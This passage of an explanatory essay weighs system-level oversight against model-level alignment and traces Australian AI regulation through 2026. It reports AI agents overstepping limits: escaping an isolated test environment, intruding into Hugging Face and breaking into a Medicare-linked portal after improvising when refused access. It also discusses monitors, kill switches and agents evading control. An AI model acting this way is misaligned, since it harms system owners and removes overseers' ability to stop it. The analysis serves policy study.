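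There are signs that developers can train models to have such judgement. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published before the July incidents, reports that some researchers had become more optimistic. Models learn much about human values from their training text, and developers have been able to correct mistakes from one model to the next. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman.

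Zhu's article suggests the reply that nobody can verify a model's judgement in every situation it may meet, whereas if an agent gets past one barrier, another can still catch it. The model in Anthropic's test did exercise judgement, but badly. In July, Hugging Face's security team and detection tools stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked its models to it. OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident happened partly because those guardrails were switched off, though the agents also got past the isolation, which was switched on.

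Zhu holds his opponents to the standard of a "perfectly trustworthy" model, which is rather easy to fail. They need only a model that is trustworthy enough for its job, a much lower standard. His own layers would also fail if they had to be perfect.

Anthropic's tests give both approaches some support. The company's mistake in the access settings exposed real systems, and the model's reasoning kept the attack going. Correct settings would have kept the attack inside the test, while a more careful model would have stopped despite the mistake and might also stop after a different one. But engineers can check access settings before a test much more easily than they can check how careful a model is. Both kinds of failure will probably become more dangerous as models grow more capable, unless safeguards and alignment improve too.

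### Where the two views part

In practice the two approaches depend on each other. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of how to train models from written principles, includes a specification under which a model should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The stated reason is that training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it is unaware of. This model-level safeguard rests on Zhu's assumption that the model may be wrong. It also helps his layers, since an agent is much easier to supervise when it does not try to evade supervision.

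*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research on both alignment and control. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the report, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its principles for managing agents include giving them the least access they need and being able to interrupt them. The report says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which supports Zhu's view that organisations should improve their systems without waiting for better models. It also warns that people may struggle to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI.

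The remaining disagreement is about agents more capable than the people and tools checking them. The last step in Zhu's plan is to keep the power to intervene and stop an AI, which assumes that the agent cannot defeat that power or escape notice for long enough to make it useless. That is a reasonable assumption for a booking assistant, but if an agent can break out of a leading AI company's test environment, advocates of model-level safety can argue that developers need strong evidence of good behaviour before running it, and that adding more layers is no substitute. Zhu doesn't say in his article when an organisation should judge its layers too weak and leave an agent switched off.

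Recent evidence makes that question more urgent. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release. They agree with Zhu that oversight is increasingly critical because alignment is not solved. But they found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

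## Australian AI rules and who should control supervision

In his August 2026 article, Zhu also asks whether supervision of AI agents should be controlled by the company that makes them or by the organisation or country responsible for the outcome. He leans towards the organisation or country. By then he had contributed to several pieces of Australian government guidance, and the government had proposed compulsory AI rules, dropped them and promised them again. Ministers made those decisions, and Zhu's advisory work doesn't show that he agreed with any of them.

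### The guidance he contributed to

Zhu's CSIRO staff profile lists contributions to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, to guidance on AI assurance, and to guidance on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content. It does not specify which parts he worked on.

Assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that a system does what it should, through tests, documents or audits. For example, a bank might provide evidence that its chatbot rarely leaks account numbers. A label is a notice to readers that AI produced a picture or text, while a watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. A developer can make its model add a watermark, but labelling also depends on people and organisations outside the model, because each publisher who reuses a picture has to keep its label.

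The government released the Standard on 5 September 2024, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced it as guidance for businesses. It has ten policy guardrails. Australian researchers quoted and criticised several of them that week in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments for journalists.

Guardrail 5 is to enable human control or intervention "to achieve meaningful human oversight". The bank could meet it through the staff who oversee its chatbot, without changing the model, so this guardrail works entirely at system level.

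Guardrail 4 applies at both levels. Organisations should test their models and systems, then monitor the system once people are using it. The bank might check how often the model misreads a question, test the whole chatbot with its real permissions and data, and later watch the logs and complaints. The later steps matter because, as University of Adelaide psychologist Carolyn Semmler pointed out, some risks appear only when people use a model to complete a task or make a decision, so nobody can predict them from the model's performance alone.

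Under guardrail 8, organisations in the AI supply chain should tell one another enough about their data, models and systems to manage the risks. For example, a developer might warn the bank that an update has made its model more likely to guess. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University expected this to be difficult because companies protect their data and methods. The bank needs the developer's cooperation to follow the guardrail, but because the standard is voluntary, it can only ask for it.

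These guardrails fit Zhu's system-level approach, and he gave an ICMI keynote on "meaningful oversight" a year later. But the phrase is common in AI policy, so the resemblance is not evidence that he wrote the clause.

Paul Salmon, the human factors professor who shares Zhu's interest in whole systems, called the Standard a step in the right direction. He also said it was unclear how organisations could follow it or what criteria would show whether they had. The Standard therefore left part of the gap between principles and practice that Zhu's group had criticised.

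### From compulsory rules to existing laws and back

On the day it released the Standard, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Its paper offered a definition of "high-risk" and three ways to make the guardrails law: adding them to existing regulations as needed, passing framework legislation to adapt those regulations, or passing a separate AI Act. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University thought the voluntary and mandatory guardrails were "pretty much the same", with subtle differences. The government encouraged businesses to treat the voluntary Standard as preparation for the law.

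Instead of passing the law, the government published a National AI Plan in late 2025 that relied on existing laws. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* described this as a major backflip. Existing laws do cover some AI harms. Consumer law on misleading conduct, for example, can apply whether or not AI is involved, including when a bank's chatbot misleads a customer about a fee.

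The legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, doubted that this was enough. AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, which makes it hard to establish who is legally responsible for a harm, and Australian courts had heard almost no test cases in areas such as negligence, discrimination and consumer law. The government had also scrapped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts. The researchers noted that Australia had abandoned the mandatory guardrails around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and asked whether a new US government in 2028 would change Australian policy again.

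The plan did include an Australian AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton had announced in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The government pledged $29.9 million to set it up, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the Institute would monitor and test emerging AI capabilities and advise ministers and existing regulators, so it would provide expertise to regulators rather than regulate AI itself.

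The Institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026, and Fraser (2026) mentioned the recent appointment of a general manager in July. That month, Wells, Rishworth and colleagues said in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Institute was testing frontier systems and had a partnership with CSIRO that included alignment research.

According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised on 15 July 2026 to legislate national AI standards drafted by a new Office of AI in his department, and the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. The law firm White & Case called this a reversal from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework in its *Australian AI Update*. In August, a parliamentary committee on AI was appointed, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation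 and policy* (2026).

An OpenAI agent broke into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, two months after Albanese's speech, so it does not explain the reversal. It does seem to have shaped the details of the policy and made it more urgent.

### The November 2026 proposals

Albanese gave those details on 10 November. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their frontier models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about each company's safety framework. A new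 regulator could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, giving it a much firmer role than in the 2025 plan.

The government also published and accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of how Australia handles AI-driven cyber incidents, though several would only have agencies consider a measure. One possibility, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could be guilty if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which could matter when an agent has chosen its own method. In early December 2026, all of this was still a plan for legislation.

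The proposed independent evaluations may look mainly at what a model can do, but the proposed security controls and incident reports concern the organisation and software around it. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, thought the proposals still covered only half of the problem. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), he welcomed the move to compulsory rules but called the Medicare breach a failure of permissions as well as reporting. The agent had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop, so it improvised when it was denied access.

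Arora wants to require a "delegated-autonomy boundary" for every deployed agent, a document that sets out what the agent may do unsupervised, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. The agent would also have to stop and report back whenever a system refused it access. Before deploying a particularly powerful agent, a company would have to justify giving it autonomy at all. He compares this justification with the safety cases engineers already prepare before deploying dangerous systems.

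His suggestions resemble the permissions and human approvals in Zhu's own list of safeguards, and they show how system-level safety could become a legal duty. They would work best if the software around the agent enforced them. A written instruction to stop would be weak protection by itself, since OpenAI's agents had already escaped an isolated test environment.

### What Zhu means by sovereign control

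Zhu's clearest published statement on control is that organisations and countries "may need to govern these supervisory systems themselves" rather than leave this to an overseas AI provider. He ends the August article by urging people to keep "sovereign control over the power to intervene and stop" an AI. In July Albanese had similarly warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". His speech was about AI policy in general, including data centres and payment for creative work, whereas Zhu was making a narrower point about who supervises AI systems.

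Zhu does not choose between voluntary and mandatory rules in the article, as republished by CSIRO, or in his staff profile. He wrote the article before the government knew about the Medicare breach and almost three months before the November announcement. He also works for a government agency, so his silence on mandatory rules in these texts is poor evidence of what he thinks.

Zhu also doesn't explain in the article what sovereign control would involve from day to day. For example, an Australian bank that runs its payment agent on an American company's model would need at least three things to do its own supervision of the agent.

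The bank would need its own logs. Each payment the agent attempts passes through the bank's software, so the bank can record it, along with the agent's instructions and the tools it uses. The provider decides how much of the model's intermediate reasoning customers can see, so the bank might have to negotiate to see more.

The bank would also need the authority and the means to stop the agent. Somebody at the bank should be able to cancel the agent's access to the payment system at any hour, without asking the provider first. The bank also needs another way to serve its customers while the agent is off, because otherwise managers will be reluctant to stop it.

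Lastly, it would need people who can tell from the logs that something is wrong. Finding people with this expertise is a national problem too. After the November announcement, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked about the people who would test models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?"

A country would need some of the same powers in law. Xinhua's account of the November proposals includes evaluation, notification and penalties, but no power to order a company to stop an agent. A fine after the event may encourage companies to be careful, but it does not let Australia intervene in the way Zhu has in mind.

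### Supervising a model made overseas

The bank may own its logs and off switch but still know little about the model. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, raised this problem in 2024. He argued that Australians have little practical control over "black box" AI systems, so regulation should push developers to make their products safe by design. In his view, developers are usually best placed to manage the risks. Bello y Villarino and Fraser add that Australia has limited influence over those developers because it is not a major AI power.

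This objection doesn't defeat Zhu's claim, because the bank can stop an agent without understanding it. Cancelling a credential works the same way whoever trained the model. But deciding when to cancel it is much harder without insight into the model, and the provider could update the model and make the bank's earlier tests out of date. Even OpenAI's staff, who had far better access than any customer, misjudged the early warnings in June.

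Running the supervisory AI locally would help somewhat, because no provider could block its requests, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Building it on a different model might also avoid some of the agent's blind spots. But unless Australia trained that model itself, it would still depend on somebody else's training and have only limited knowledge of the resulting faults.

The Medicare breach is a harder case for sovereign control. Australia was not using the agent that broke into the portal, so it had no logs of the agent's reasoning and no way to turn it off. It could have protected the portal better or noticed the intrusion itself. Otherwise it depended on OpenAI to report the breach. That took about three months, and Arora says the report went to a generic inbox instead of triggering a direct alert. Compulsory notification would address the delay, provided someone in Australia is ready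 to receive the warning and act on it.

Zhu's proposal is therefore more useful for agents that Australians deploy than for foreign agents that attack them. Australia needs ordinary cybersecurity and enforceable duties on overseas developers to deal with foreign agents. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review showed that the country already had "really good cybersecurity protections". The government has not released the full report, apparently for security reasons, so outsiders can't check his claim against the review's evidence.

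### The organisations least likely to volunteer

Another weakness of voluntary guidance is that careful organisations are the most likely to follow it. Alex Jenkins of Curtin University warned in 2024 that the Standard left gaps in accountability where AI might screen job applicants or spread disinformation in elections. A recruiter that has never tested its screening software for unfairness is unlikely to adopt a standard that requires such testing. De Silva expected the first guardrail, on accountability and regulatory compliance, to deter smaller businesses, while large organisations would already have plans for managing the risks.

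Mandatory rules can reach organisations that would never volunteer, but they can also produce paperwork without much safety. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, compared the 2024 guardrails with Australia's privacy principles, which he said companies had met by hiring auditors to tick off requirements on a spreadsheet. Arora similarly criticises the November proposals because a company could satisfy them on paper while its agents worked around limits that nobody had written down.

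The November rules would also cover only some of the relevant organisations. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes them as applying to companies that develop and operate frontier models. So the gym in Zhu's booking example would probably fall outside them, although it was well placed to prevent the harm. Some other government priorities, such as a digital duty of care and work on the consumer risks of AI agents, may eventually cover such businesses.

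A gym is also unlikely to have the money or staff to run its own supervisory AI. It would probably buy supervision as part of a software package, perhaps from the same overseas company that supplies the agent, unless an Australian agency or industry body offered an affordable alternative.
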